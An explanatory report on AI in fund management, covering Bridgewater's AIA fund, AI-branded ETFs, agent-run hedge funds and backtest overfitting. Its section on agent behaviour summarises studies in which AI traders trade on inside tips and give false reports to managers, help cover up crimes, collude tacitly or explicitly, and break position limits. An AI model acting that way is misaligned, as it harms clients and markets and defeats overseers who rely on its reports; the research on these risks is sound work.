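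Bridgewater distinguishes two uses of AI (Institutional Investor, 2026). In the AIA fund, people train a machine that determines the rules. In the other funds, AI helps people turn their own intuitions into rules more efficiently. For example, a tool called Pocket Analyst lets staff do hours of exploratory research in minutes.

In the bond example, people specified both the link between growth and bond prices and the exception for high inflation. A learned model would look for both in the data. It might find exceptions that economists had missed, but it might also pick up implausible coincidences. Bridgewater says it wants its systems to understand causes as well as patterns and to write out their reasoning so that staff can find errors, though the written reasoning may not match how a system reached its decision.

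Language models also create a problem for back-testing. A model trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crisis may "predict" it from 2007 data by drawing on those accounts. A database with accurate dates cannot prevent this, because the later information is already in the model. Results with real money are therefore better evidence, and AIA Labs puts more weight on live trading than on fixed benchmarks.

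The group has published one part of its work in detail. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates the probability of events. AI agents search news sources, a supervising agent reconciles their differing forecasts, and a statistical step corrects for the typical biases of language models. On ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, the system matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, it did worse than the market consensus, but a combination of the two beat the consensus alone.

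The last result matters most for an investor, who makes money only by knowing something that prices do not yet reflect. A made-up example with two events shows how a weaker forecaster can help:

| | Event that happens | Event that does not happen | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 60% | 10% | 0.085 |
| AI system | 90% | 50% | 0.130 |
| Average of the two | 75% | 30% | 0.076 |

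The AI system is worse overall, but it makes different errors, so averaging cancels some of them. The paper reports this benefit for forecasts of events. A fund must also work out how each event would affect prices and how much to bet, and forecasting events well does not guarantee success at either. AIA Labs reported in June 2026 that even the simplest parts of an investor's job, such as filtering information, had proved surprisingly difficult for language models.

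### What people still decide

When the fund opened, Jensen said people would help with risk management, data acquisition and trade execution. He said investors often asked how the firm would stop the machine from getting out of control. He also named hallucination, a language model's tendency to make things up, as a weakness.

The firm's legal warnings are more specific about who makes the investment decisions. In one version, Bridgewater states that its AI generates the "investment logic" that the AIA strategy implements. The firm will use AI directly to choose investments and allocate assets once it has determined that this use, and the oversight of it, are consistent with its obligations to the strategy. Bridgewater is therefore describing how it decides to permit a type of use, and does not promise that anybody approves individual trades. It also warns that the AI's output will inevitably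 contain errors, possibly serious ones, and that some defects may be discovered only after substantial use in the market.

The version now on the AIA Labs page covers portfolio management, trading and risk management across the whole firm, while the earlier version covered only the AIA strategy. The wording on whether Bridgewater uses AI directly for investment decisions has also softened, from "will" to "may". The wider scope fits the firm's plan to feed AIA's tools and findings back into Pure Alpha, but it does not show how much of Pure Alpha's money AI controls today.

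In a September 2026 podcast, Jensen described two ways of using AI, according to finanzen.ch's *Schafft KI bessere Investment-Entscheidungen bei Aktien?* (2026). In one, AI supports human portfolio managers, and in the other it leads the decision while people keep control. He said both had made money so far, and he thought AI was still a few years from being clearly better than all of Bridgewater's staff together.

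### Two funds, two sets of returns

The AIA fund had about $5 billion by the end of 2025. It returned 11.9% for the year to 29 December, against 33% for Pure Alpha, according to Sen (2025) for Reuters. The average macro fund had gained 14.96% by the end of November, so the AIA fund probably trailed its peers as well. The AIA fund and Pure Alpha each gained 8.1% in the first half of 2026, according to CNA's *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility* (2026). By late September the AIA fund was up 16.4% for the year and Pure Alpha 18.4%.

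One year of returns is weak evidence about which method is better. Bridgewater sells versions of its funds with different amounts of risk, and the 2025 figures in Institutional Investor are for "Pure Alpha 18 Percent" and "AIA Labs 15". If 18 and 15 are the target standard deviations of yearly returns, in percent, and the two funds' returns are independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, so the 21-point gap in 2025 would not be unusual.

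A longer comparison also favours Pure Alpha. It lost 7.6% in 2023, gained 34% in 2025 and compounded at 11% a year from 2023 to 2025, which implies a gain of about 10% in 2024. From the start of 2024 through the first nine months of 2026, it returned roughly 22% a year, compared with 13.2% a year for the AIA strategy since late 2023. These records are too short to rule out luck. The funds are also not independent of each other, because Jensen oversees both, Pure Alpha uses AIA's tools, and AIA's system learned from Bridgewater's archive of human reasoning about markets.

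Reports of the fund's size do not quite match its returns. If the fund had $5 billion at the end of 2025 and gained 16.4%, it would have about $5.8 billion, but Reuters put it at just over $4.5 billion in October 2026. Clients may have withdrawn money, or the $5 billion may be money raised since the launch, as NDTV Profit describes it. At $4.5 billion, the fund holds about 4% of Bridgewater's assets.

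### Levels of delegation

| Fund and account | Who writes the rules | Who sets the positions | Level for positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Alpha, according to Bridgewater | People | Software applies the rules | 3 |
| Pure Alpha under Dalio, according to Copeland | People, sometimes to fit a view they already hold | About ten people | 1 or 2 |
| AIA fund, according to Bridgewater | An AI system that people train | AI leads and people keep control | Probably 3 |

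The AIA fund would be at level 2 if "control" means that staff approve each trade. Level 4 seems unlikely because Jensen assigned people to risk management, but the firm has not said how often they intervene. The AIA fund delegates more than Pure Alpha even if both are at level 3, because software also works out the rules that set its positions.

Outsiders cannot check any of these placements because the rules, the weights and the records of human intervention are private, and the returns come from unnamed sources. Visitors to Bridgewater's *Artificial Intelligence* page must acknowledge that the site omits the information they would need to consider an investment, which is available only to a limited group. Clients can ask for more, but some may not do so. Copeland says that after his book appeared, an investor with hundreds of millions of dollars in Bridgewater's funds contacted him to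 ask how the firm invested.

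## Funds run by machine-learning models and AI agents

Bridgewater's clients depend largely on what the firm tells them. Exchange-traded funds must publish a prospectus, and most list their holdings daily, so outsiders can check more of what a firm means by calling a fund "AI-run". A fund's name, its legal documents and the way it approves trades may imply different levels of delegation to AI.

### The label and the legal documents

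Some funds sold on their AI leave the final decision to people. *Six Years, Two ETFs* (2025), by the US fund company Exchange Traded Concepts, promotes funds that use stock-picking software from the South Korean firm Qraft. Its closing disclosures describe a sister fund, the LG QRAFT AI-Powered U.S. Large Cap Core ETF. Qraft's system chooses and weights about 100 companies, and the fund's adviser expects to trade on those recommendations but "has full discretion over investment decisions". As described, that is level 2, but the disclosures do not show how often the adviser rejects a recommendation.

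Other funds have AI in their names, but their prospectuses describe a much simpler process. The index behind Alpha Architect's *Merlyn.AI Bull-Rider Bear-Fighter ETF* relies on a "Bull/Bear Indicator" to estimate whether US share prices are advancing or face an elevated risk of decline, which a short written rule could also do.

Legal documents can also restrict a model. Solactive's *Methodology Change* (2025) caps the expected tracking error of one AI-branded index of US shares at 2.6%. Tracking error is the standard deviation of the yearly gap between an index's return and its benchmark's, so this gap should stay within 2.6 percentage points in about two years out of three. If the selected shares would exceed the limit, Solactive calculates a modified list.

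### AIEQ, an index fund whose index is a forecast

The AI Powered Equity ETF (AIEQ) has traded since October 2017. EquBot, which built the model, called the fund the world's first ETF powered by AI in *AI Powered Equity ETF (AIEQ) Launches on NYSE Arca*. At launch it was an active fund that ranked shares by their probability of benefiting from current economic conditions, trends and events.

AIEQ has since become an index fund. EquBot's model runs on IBM's Watson platform and analyses news, social media, analysts' reports and financial statements on thousands of US companies. It learns from up to ten years of historical data and applies the results to recent figures and news. EquBot uses a secret weighting method to turn the output into an index, which it updates every month. In November 2026 the fund held 161 companies, and American Express made up 8.7% of its assets, almost twice the weight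 of the next largest holding.

The managers exercise little judgement, as in any index fund, but a model's forecasts determine what is in the index. Trackinsight, a fund data service, lists AIEQ as passively managed, so statistics on index funds can include money that follows forecasts, although the sum here is tiny. The trading is at level 3. Amplify ETFs, which now runs the fund, does not say whether anyone at EquBot reviews each month's list before it takes effect.

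Amplify ETFs reports that the fund has $110.8 million in assets and charges 0.75% a year, or $75 on a $10,000 investment. The cheapest funds tracking the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, charge about $3 on the same amount. The fund has 2.3 million shares outstanding, down from 3.6 million in an older, undated listing, *Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF*, so investors have, on balance, redeemed more than a third of its shares since that listing.

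Amplify compares AIEQ's returns only with EquBot's own index. Over the year to the end of October 2026, the fund returned 6.58% and the index 7.35%. The gap is about the size of the fee, so the fund tracks the index accurately, but the comparison does not show whether EquBot's selections were good.

AIEQ compares less well with the wider market. It gained 125% in the nine years from its launch to the end of October 2026, or 9.4% a year. The S&P 500's yearly returns, with dividends included, compound to about 148% from the start of 2018 to the end of 2024 alone.

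AIEQ looks better against other funds. ETF Database's *Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF* showed in June 2026 that the fund had returned 19.1% a year over three years, against 14.3% for the average fund in its category, and 6.6% a year over five years, against 4.7%. Over the latest year it trailed the category average by two percentage points. These figures depend heavily on the dates. By the end of October, AIEQ's five-year return had fallen to 3.1% a year, mostly because the five-year period now began when the fund's price was higher.

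### How often AI-driven funds trade

In October 2024, the IMF reported in its *Global Financial Stability Report* that AI-driven ETFs managed less than $1 billion in total and traded far more than other ETFs. Abbas, Cohen and colleagues (2024) report in *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* that these funds replace all their holdings about once a month. A typical actively managed equity ETF takes much longer than a year to do so.

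The IMF also examined three AI-driven ETFs during the market turmoil of March 2020 and found that their turnover rose, which it treated as some evidence of procyclical trading, or trading that amplifies market movements. The evidence is thin because it covers three funds in one crisis. Turnover also includes purchases, so the increase does not prove that the funds sold shares as prices fell. The funds were also too small to have moved the market much.

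Newer figures are scarce. Weiss Ratings' *Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF* gives AIEQ's turnover as 804%, without specifying the year. US funds calculate turnover by dividing the smaller of their purchases and sales over a year by their average assets. At 804%, AIEQ replaces its portfolio about eight times a year and holds a share for about six and a half weeks on average, which is slower than the IMF's monthly figure but still very fast. The chip designer Nvidia was the fund's largest holding in June 2026, at 7.4% of assets, but was no longer in the top ten by November.

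Rapid trading costs money on top of the fee. If each purchase or sale cost 0.02% of its value, a turnover of 804% would cost 8.04 × 2 × 0.02%, or 0.32% of the fund a year. That would equal more than 40% of the 0.75% fee.

Some AI funds trade less than this. The Merlyn.AI fund's turnover was 192% in its first year. A 2022 study by Chen and Ren, cited in the IMF report, found that AI-powered mutual funds traded less than funds run by people. The AI funds also outperformed the human-run ones, though not the market. How often a fund trades depends partly on the forecast horizon its developers choose. A model that forecasts returns over the next month will tend to change its holdings more often than one that forecasts the next three years.

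### Closed funds and survivorship bias

Exchange Traded Concepts published *Six Years, Two ETFs* for the anniversary of two Qraft funds, QRFT and AMOM. Qraft's software scored shares on quality, size, valuation, momentum and low risk for QRFT, while AMOM concentrated on momentum. In 2024 AMOM returned 35.6% and QRFT 21.4%, compared with 25.0% for the S&P 500. The company presented AMOM's result as a success and QRFT's as close to the market, although QRFT trailed the index by 3.6 percentage points. Firms that launch several funds usually have at least one good result to advertise.

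QRFT last traded on 21 July 2026, with $15.7 million of assets, according to Stock Analysis' *QRAFT AI-Enhanced U.S. Large Cap ETF (QRFT)*. At that size, its 0.75% fee would have brought in about $118,000 a year, very little to cover an adviser, a software licence and administration. Two other Qraft funds closed with it, according to Ultumus' *New ETF Listings*.

QRFT had attracted too little money, and poor returns do not seem to explain its closure. ETF Database's *QRAFT AI Enhanced U.S. Large Cap ETF* shows that the fund had returned 10.8% a year over five years, compared with 8.2% for its category.

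Closures make it harder to judge AI-driven funds as a group, because a comparison that leaves out closed funds has survivorship bias. The effect can be large because closures are common. Charles Schwab's *What Happens if Your ETF Closes?* cites 2024 Morningstar data showing that 31% of ordinary ETFs had closed.

Suppose 100 funds have no skill, and each one's yearly gap to its index has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Over ten years, luck alone would give their average gaps a standard deviation of 4/√10, or about 1.3 points. If the worst 31 funds close, the remaining 69 will appear to have beaten their indexes by about 0.65 points a year on average. Real closures depend on size as well as returns, so the bias is usually smaller. But a list of AI-driven funds made today would still omit QRFT, whatever its returns.

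### Hedge funds that use AI agents

Hedge funds do not have to publish a prospectus or their returns, so most information about agent-run funds comes from interviews with founders and from unnamed sources. In 2024, most of the market participants the IMF consulted were uncomfortable with AI generating and executing trades without human oversight. All of them expected people to stay involved for the next three to five years, especially in large capital allocations. Apoorva Mehta, a co-founder of the grocery delivery company Instacart, started the hedge fund firm Abundance in 2025.

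Thousands of bots at Abundance search the internet for ideas, research companies, choose shares to buy or sell short, decide how much to bet and place the trades, according to News India Times' *Hedge Fund Launched By Instacart Co-Founder Has AI Call Shots*. AI alone runs some of the firm's stock-picking strategies, and people will have some role in others now in development. The firm has ten staff, so if 1,000 bots each wrote one research note a day, every employee would have 100 to read. Any human review of these strategies therefore has to concentrate on limits and totals.

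Mehta claims that the firm's returns have beaten several indexes but would not name them. This is nearly worthless as evidence, because almost any fund will beat some of the hundreds of indexes that exist. Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund firm Citadel, argued in late 2025 that generative AI was not helping hedge funds beat the market.

Poesis is more cautious. Its job advertisement *Founding Quant Developer* promised a new "foundation model" for investing in US shares, which would predict market movements and outperform "legacy managers". But in AI Clarity, the strategy it launched, agents propose trades, and people approve them and set the risk limits. HedgeCo Insights' *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis's AI-Run Equity Strategy* (2026) calls the strategy "AI-run" in its headline, but the article describes level 2.

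AI Clarity has traded its founders' money since August 2026. The founders are Alex Popa, a former money manager at Capital Group, a large US fund company, and Charles Elkan, who led machine learning at Goldman Sachs. They plan to admit outside investors in early 2027 and charge 1% of assets a year plus 20% of profits. The strategy lost 0.3% in October 2026, when the S&P 500 fell by almost 1%. That month is weak evidence that its agents can pick shares, because AI Clarity can also short share indexes to reduce its exposure to the market. A fund with 30% exposure would lose about 0.3% when the market falls by 1%, even if it picked its shares at random.

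Poesis may find it harder to keep the approval step as it grows. It has ten employees, and people familiar with its plans expect it to manage billions of dollars with fewer than 100. If it added a faster strategy that made hundreds of trades a day, nobody would have time to read every proposal.

A third firm, Lumenai Investments, announced a "fully agentic" fund for June 2026 in *Lumenai to Launch First Fully Agentic AI Hedge Fund* (2026). The fund would be at level 3, with agents originating and evaluating investments and managing their risk while people concentrated on governance, risk supervision and strategy. The announcement included no returns because the fund had no operating history. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, cites research on how multi-agent systems fail in production and argues that plans for agent-run portfolios are further from a system an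 institution could use than they appear.

| System | Whose money | What people approve | Published return | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Mostly the firm's own; it raised $100 million by selling equity in itself | No individual trades in the strategies that AI runs alone | None, only a claim to have beaten unnamed indexes | 3 or 4 |
| Poesis's AI Clarity | The founders'; amount not published | Every trade | −0.3% in October 2026 | 2 |
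| Man Group's AlphaGPT | Clients of the funds that use its signals | Each signal before it goes live | No return of its own, since it is a research tool | 2 for research |

Abundance, the firm that has gone furthest so far in delegating investment decisions to AI, mostly risks its own capital. If one of its agents makes a disastrous trade, the losses fall mainly on the firm and its shareholders. That will change if Abundance takes outside money, as it plans to.

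### One week without approval

Poesis has also tested teams of agents that ran two strategies for one week without needing approval, according to The Insider. One was a long-term strategy in the style of the investor Warren Buffett. The other was a fast, market-neutral strategy, which balances shares it owns against shares it has sold short so that market-wide movements largely cancel out. Both stayed within their mandates, the rules on what they were allowed to do.

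Over a five-day trading week, the two strategies together provided ten days of evidence. If each had a 10% chance of breaking its mandate on any given day, the chance of ten days without a breach would still be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. At a 1% chance per day, it would be 90%, although a fund with that failure rate would break its mandate two or three times a year. Ten days without a breach rule out, with 95% confidence, only daily failure rates above about 26%.

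The test was especially easy for the long-term strategy, because a week is less than 1% of a three-year holding period and a patient investor might hardly trade at all in that time. The trial was also too short to show how the agents would respond to different market conditions, such as a crash. Even agents that obey every rule in their mandate can choose bad investments.

### The best of 100 worthless strategies

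Since live records are short, firms rely on backtests, which can mislead even if every number in them is correct. When researchers try many strategies and keep the best, its record reflects the luck that helped it win as well as any real skill, a problem called backtest overfitting.

Suppose a firm tests 100 worthless strategies on ten years of data. Each has a true average return of zero before costs, with a standard deviation of 10% a year. Over the ten years, their average returns will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 10/√10, or 3.16% a year.

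The best of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore appear to have earned

2.5 × 3.16% ≈ 7.9% a year

for ten years. Someone who saw only this strategy would calculate that a worthless one had a 0.6% chance of doing so well, and might invest. But that probability applies to a single strategy chosen in advance. The chance that at least one of the 100 would finish two standard errors above zero is 90%. In live trading, the winner's expected return is still zero, and it loses money once the firm pays for its trades.

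One defence is to demand stronger evidence as a firm tests more strategies. To keep the chance of a false winner among 100 strategies at 5%, the threshold must rise from about 1.6 standard errors to about 3.3, which means an average return of 10.4% a year in this example. This threshold is too strict if many of the strategies are small variations on one idea, because the firm has then made fewer than 100 independent attempts.

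A firm can also hold back some data and test on it only the strategy that performs best on the rest. A worthless strategy has about a 2% chance of finishing at least two standard errors above zero on fresh data. This protection disappears if researchers reuse the reserved data each time a strategy fails, because they are then selecting on that data too.

Live trading is the cleanest test, but it is slow. Even if the winner could really earn 7.9% a year, it would need more than six years of trading for its returns to reach two standard errors above zero.

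AI agents make this problem worse because they make it easy to test many signals. The several dozen AlphaGPT signals that people at Man Group have approved are hard to judge without knowing how many it tried. If an agent tested 1,000 worthless signals, about 23 would pass a threshold of two standard errors by luck.

Human reviewers can reject signals that make no economic sense. This helps filter out crude coincidences, such as a link between share prices and rainfall in an unrelated country. It helps less when the agent also writes the explanation, because a language model can produce a plausible story for almost any pattern. Approval is a stronger check if reviewers see a log of every attempt, including the failures.

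Some backtests would be misleading even without overfitting. Stanford's business school describes an experiment in which an AI analyst adjusted the portfolios of investment funds in a 30-year market simulation. It changed roughly half of its holdings every quarter and increased returns sixfold. Much of the gain came from giving one team a modern tool in past markets where no one else had it. An investor who buys the same tool today competes with others who have it, and their trades push prices towards the model's forecasts before the investor can profit.

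## How AI agents behave when they are given money to trade

Returns do not show how an agent earned them. An agent can make money while it breaks its limits, misleads its managers or trades in step with rival firms' agents. Researchers have tested for such conduct mostly in simulations, where an agent can break the law without harming anybody. Four kinds of behaviour are easy to confuse:

| Behaviour | What the agent does | In the $100 million fund |
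|---|---|---|
| Breach of mandate | Makes a trade that the law, the client or the firm forbids | Buys $2.2 million of a share when the cap is $2 million |
| Concealment | Has a fact that its manager needs, and omits or misstates it | Knows that the holding is $2.2 million and reports $2 million |
| Herding | Follows other traders against its own information | Sells a share that its signal favours, because other funds are selling |
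| Tacit collusion | Competes less than it could, as its rivals do, so that all of them profit without an agreement | Keeps its orders small while a rival does the same |

Two agents that sell the same share because they read the same bad news are neither herding nor colluding. Herding and tacit collusion can both happen without any fund breaking its mandate, so a compliance officer who checks one fund's trades against its limits would miss them.

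### The insider-trading experiment

The best-known test of whether an AI trader will break the rules and hide it dates from 2023. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave GPT-4 the role of Alpha, an automated trader at a fictional firm under pressure to perform. A colleague tipped Alpha off about an unannounced merger. Trading on such information is illegal, and management had said that it disapproved of it. Nobody told GPT-4 to use the tip or to lie about it, but it bought the shares and left the tip out of its report to its manager.

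Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the probability of the illegal trade changed substantially as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, went from permissive to strongly discouraging. The experiment showed that a model could behave this way without being told to, but no single rate from it applies to trading agents in general.

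A member of a Bank of Italy team reported that attempts to replicate the illegal trades failed before the team got models to break financial rules. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024), a model plays the head of a financial firm that could repay its debts with customers' money. GPT-4o misused the money in every baseline run, although it listed this as a violation when asked about it in the abstract. The team suspected that most models treat a legal penalty as one more cost to weigh against profit.

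### Seven models, alone and in teams

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, reran the insider-trading scenario on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. They tested each model both as a single agent and as a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third made the trade and reported to the manager. They ran every combination of four system prompts and five kinds of pressure 100 times with each model, for a total of 14,000 single-agent runs and 14,000 team runs.

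| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Gave a false report, among runs with the trade | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception when questioned, among runs with a false report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams made the illegal trade almost twice as often, but once an agent had made it, a false report was about equally likely in both settings. The experiment does not establish why teams made the trade more often. It may be because the deciding agent receives a finished recommendation in which the tip is only one of several arguments.

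The risk of detection and instructions to act lawfully restrained single agents much more than teams. Single agents traded on an inside tip in 45.4% of runs when the scenario described detection as unlikely, and in 22.1% when it described regulators as watching closely. For teams, the rate fell only from 67.5% to 61.5%. When a prompt told agents to act lawfully and refuse to use inside information, but the scenario threatened the firm with closure and the agent with deletion, single agents traded on the tip in 10% of runs and teams in 91%. In one condition, single agents that had already rejected the tip on legal and ethical grounds still traded on it a third of the time.

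These rates do not measure how often an illegal trade would get past a real firm's controls. Compliance staff who knew about the merger would normally put the share on a restricted list, and the order system would reject the purchase. That protection fails if only the agent receives the tip, as in the scenario. The test also follows a fixed script with one decision at the end, and every agent in a team runs on the same model.

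Onyame and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour away. They fine-tuned the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, and then shifted each model's word choices towards those of a small model trained for honesty. The share of runs that included the trade, the false report and the continued deception fell from 31% to 6% for single agents and from 62% to 15% for teams. Under the threat of closure, however, the trained teams still made the illegal trade in more than half of runs with every prompt except the ethical one.

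It is difficult to say whether models have improved since 2023 because the later studies changed the scenario, prompts and scoring. The seven models also came out in 2024 and early 2025, well before today's strongest systems. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a test outside trading that covers some newer models, researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits and then instructed them to help cover up crimes. Twelve complied in at least half of the runs. The four that resisted were Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2. Sonnet 3.5 was one of the older models, so its developer's training probably mattered more than its release date.

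### Why a false report is hard to interpret

Shkolnikov argues that a false report does not show why the model gave it. If a program flipped one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it, it would trade and hide the fact a quarter of the time without intending to deceive anyone. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4 its role and objective. They also sampled its words with some randomness, so it could produce a false statement even if it assigned the truth a higher probability.

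To separate these explanations, Shkolnikov measured how strongly two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, favoured denial before they produced any words. In some versions the manager already knew about the tip, and in others she did not. When she did not know, the preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. Random answers would not produce that difference, but its size depended on how the question was worded. The gaps for Gemma and Qwen were 59 and 25 points with positive wording, and only 8 points and 1 point with negative wording.

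The models also concealed the tip much more when the prompt suggested how to do it, by presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. The preference for concealment was about 48 points higher for Gemma and 24 points higher for Qwen than when the prompt gave only a motive for hiding the tip. Some of what looks like scheming in such scenarios may therefore come from what the prompt suggests.

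A false report from an agent would harm a fund whatever its cause, but the best remedy depends on the cause. If an agent conceals more from a manager who does not already know the facts, sending compliance staff copies of everything the agent receives is safer than relying on asking the agent.

### Limits broken by miscounting

Many breaches of trading limits involve no deception. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models simulated accounts of $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies and US shares at live prices for 30 days in April and May 2026. The agents could trade every four hours. Their instructions included hard limits, such as total exposure of no more than five times the account's value, and a program checked whether the agents complied. The pass rates were 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 88% for DeepSeek V3.2, 83% for Grok 4.20, 68% for GPT-5.4 and 61% for Qwen3-Max.

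A common breach was putting too much into one asset. The agents often had the correct rule but miscalculated the total from their existing holding, the new order and the latest price. In the $100 million fund, an agent with $1.6 million of a share might order another $600,000, check only the order against the $2 million cap and end up $200,000 over it.

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both gained about 5.7%, although one broke hard limits much more often than the other, so their returns did not reflect this difference. An agent could also make a correct trade but explain it poorly, and some of DeepSeek's decisions followed the rules but relied on wrong portfolio figures.

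An ordinary order system would have blocked many of these trades, because it calculates exposure itself instead of relying on the agent's arithmetic. The pass rates measure how far a fund could trust an agent without such a system, and they are weak evidence of how often a fund with one would exceed its limits.

Rules that require no arithmetic seem easier for the strongest models. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, agents ran shops and were fined for trading without a required approval. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 incurred no fines, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines. The shops sold goods, not securities, so the result is only indirect evidence about investing.

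### How learning traders collude without communicating

Researchers have studied tacit collusion mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn the most. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several such programs had better information than other traders about an asset's value. The programs learned to earn more than they would have by competing, without any agreement or messages between them.

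An invented example shows how. Two programs know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. If each buys 4,000, the price rises by $8 and each earns 4,000 × $4 = $16,000. This is the competitive outcome, because neither can do better by changing its own order. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each earns $18,000. But then either program could buy 4,500 and earn $20,250 at the other's expense. Collusion can survive this temptation as follows:

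1. Each program tries different order sizes and records the profits that follow, given the last price it saw.
2. When one program buys 4,500, the price rises by $7.50 instead of $6. The other program cannot see the order, but it can see the price.
3. Both programs learn to respond to an unusually high price by buying 4,000 each for a few rounds, which cuts their profits to $16,000.
4. The large order gained $2,250 once and now costs $2,000 in every round of reduced profits. If that lasts two rounds or more, the large order loses money overall, and the programs settle on 3,000.

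Dou and colleagues call this a price-trigger strategy. It works only if the price reveals who is competing harder. If other investors' random trades often move the price by $1.50 or more, a high price no longer shows that a rival placed a large order.

Programs can also end up colluding because they share a flaw in how they learn. Suppose both buy 4,000 in a round when random buying pushes the price up by another $5. Each loses $4,000, lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and rarely tries them again, so the estimate stays too low. With orders of 3,000, each would still have earned $3,000 in that round. An unusually good result does not have the same lasting effect, because the program repeats the order and soon earns ordinary profits. Programs that learn in the same way can therefore drift towards small orders together, and all of them profit from the weaker competition.

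In the example, the price rises by only $6 when the share is worth $12 more, so investors who sell get less than they would under competition. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves deny that there was one. That objection to the word is fair and may matter in court, but it does not explain the extra profits. Informed traders always hold back somewhat to avoid revealing what they know, and Dou and colleagues find profits above the level this caution produces.

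Trading programs may not get the chance to learn this in real markets. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, says it studies how programs behave once their learning has stabilised in an endlessly repeated game. A fund would lose money on the mistakes its program made while learning, and its rivals would keep changing their own models. If the pattern did emerge, though, position limits would not stop it, because small orders comply with them.

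Language models can collude more openly if they can exchange messages. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes simulated auctions in which the model o3 scored the agents' conduct for illegality. The share of games with a score of at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. o3 was also one of the contestants, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Because this collusion is explicit, a firm that logged its agents' messages could find it.

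### Do language models herd more than people?

Herding can be rational. Suppose each trader has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and the purchases of two earlier traders reveal that their hints were good. If the next trader's hint is bad, there is still a 70% chance that the asset is good. If the price hasn't changed, she should buy, and so should everyone after her, so their purchases reveal nothing about their own hints. Economists call this an information cascade. If the price rises after each purchase, it already reflects the earlier hints, so she has more reason to follow her own.

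Hansen and Lee used language models to repeat a herding experiment originally run on finance professionals. The models followed their private signals 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). Cascades appeared in up to 9% of the models' decisions and roughly 20% of the professionals'. But the task gave each agent a clear signal and a simple choice. No experiment has tested whether agents herd more when markets are under stress, which is when herding would do the most damage.

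Results from simulated markets with less guidance are mixed. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), most models kept prices near the asset's underlying value and produced milder bubbles than people do. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), agents in a simulated auction showed well-known behavioural patterns of human investors.

Agents can also make the same trade without copying each other. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) found that language models' behaviour varied less than that of human participants. Suppose each of 100 funds has a 10% chance of selling a particular stock on a given day. If they decide independently, more than 25 will almost never sell on the same day, but if they all use the same model and data, all 100 might sell on one day in ten. Each agent would be following its own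 signal, so a test for herding would not detect any, and a compliance officer at any one fund would see a normal sale.

### Contests with real money

In live contests, models can lose real money, but the results show more about risk-taking than about obedience. In autumn 2025, the AI lab Nof1 ran the first season of Alpha Arena, giving six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures for just over two weeks. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231, DeepSeek finished with $10,489, and the other four lost between 42% and 59% of their money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports a larger loss of 63% for GPT-5, which finished last. Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini bet on falling prices more often than the others, and Claude rarely did.

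Models could lose heavily in the Alpha Arena contest without breaking their mandates. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that the contest gave them a single goal, to maximise profit, and allowed leverage. At ten times leverage, a 5% move against a position wipes out half of the money behind it. A hedge fund's risk staff would normally cut positions long before a loss of that size, and a client's mandate would probably forbid that much leverage. Alpha Arena shows how some models trade without such limits.

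The largest record of agents trading real money comes from a service that let users fund and configure their own trading agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts that traded small, speculative cryptocurrencies for 21 days in February and March 2026. Every account used the same model, Qwen3-235B, which the system called about 100 times a day per account. The researchers concluded that the software and settings around the model determined how the agents behaved, so the same model could behave differently inside a hedge fund with stricter limits. For the same reason, Poesis's one-week trial, in which two agent-run strategies kept to their mandates, tested the firm's controls as well as its agents.

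## When people override a systematic fund

An override is a human action that changes or stops what a systematic fund's model would have done. If the software cuts its own positions under a rule that people wrote in advance, nobody has overridden it. If a manager blocks that cut, she has. There are four main kinds:

| Override | In the $100 million fund | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting total positions | The manager sells half of every holding and keeps the cash | The model still picks the shares, at half the size |
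| Excluding a security | She bars one company whose price has stopped responding to ordinary news | Every other forecast |
| Switching off a model | She stops using the momentum score | The other scores |
| Rewriting a model | Researchers change a parameter or refit the model to newer data | A new version with no live record |

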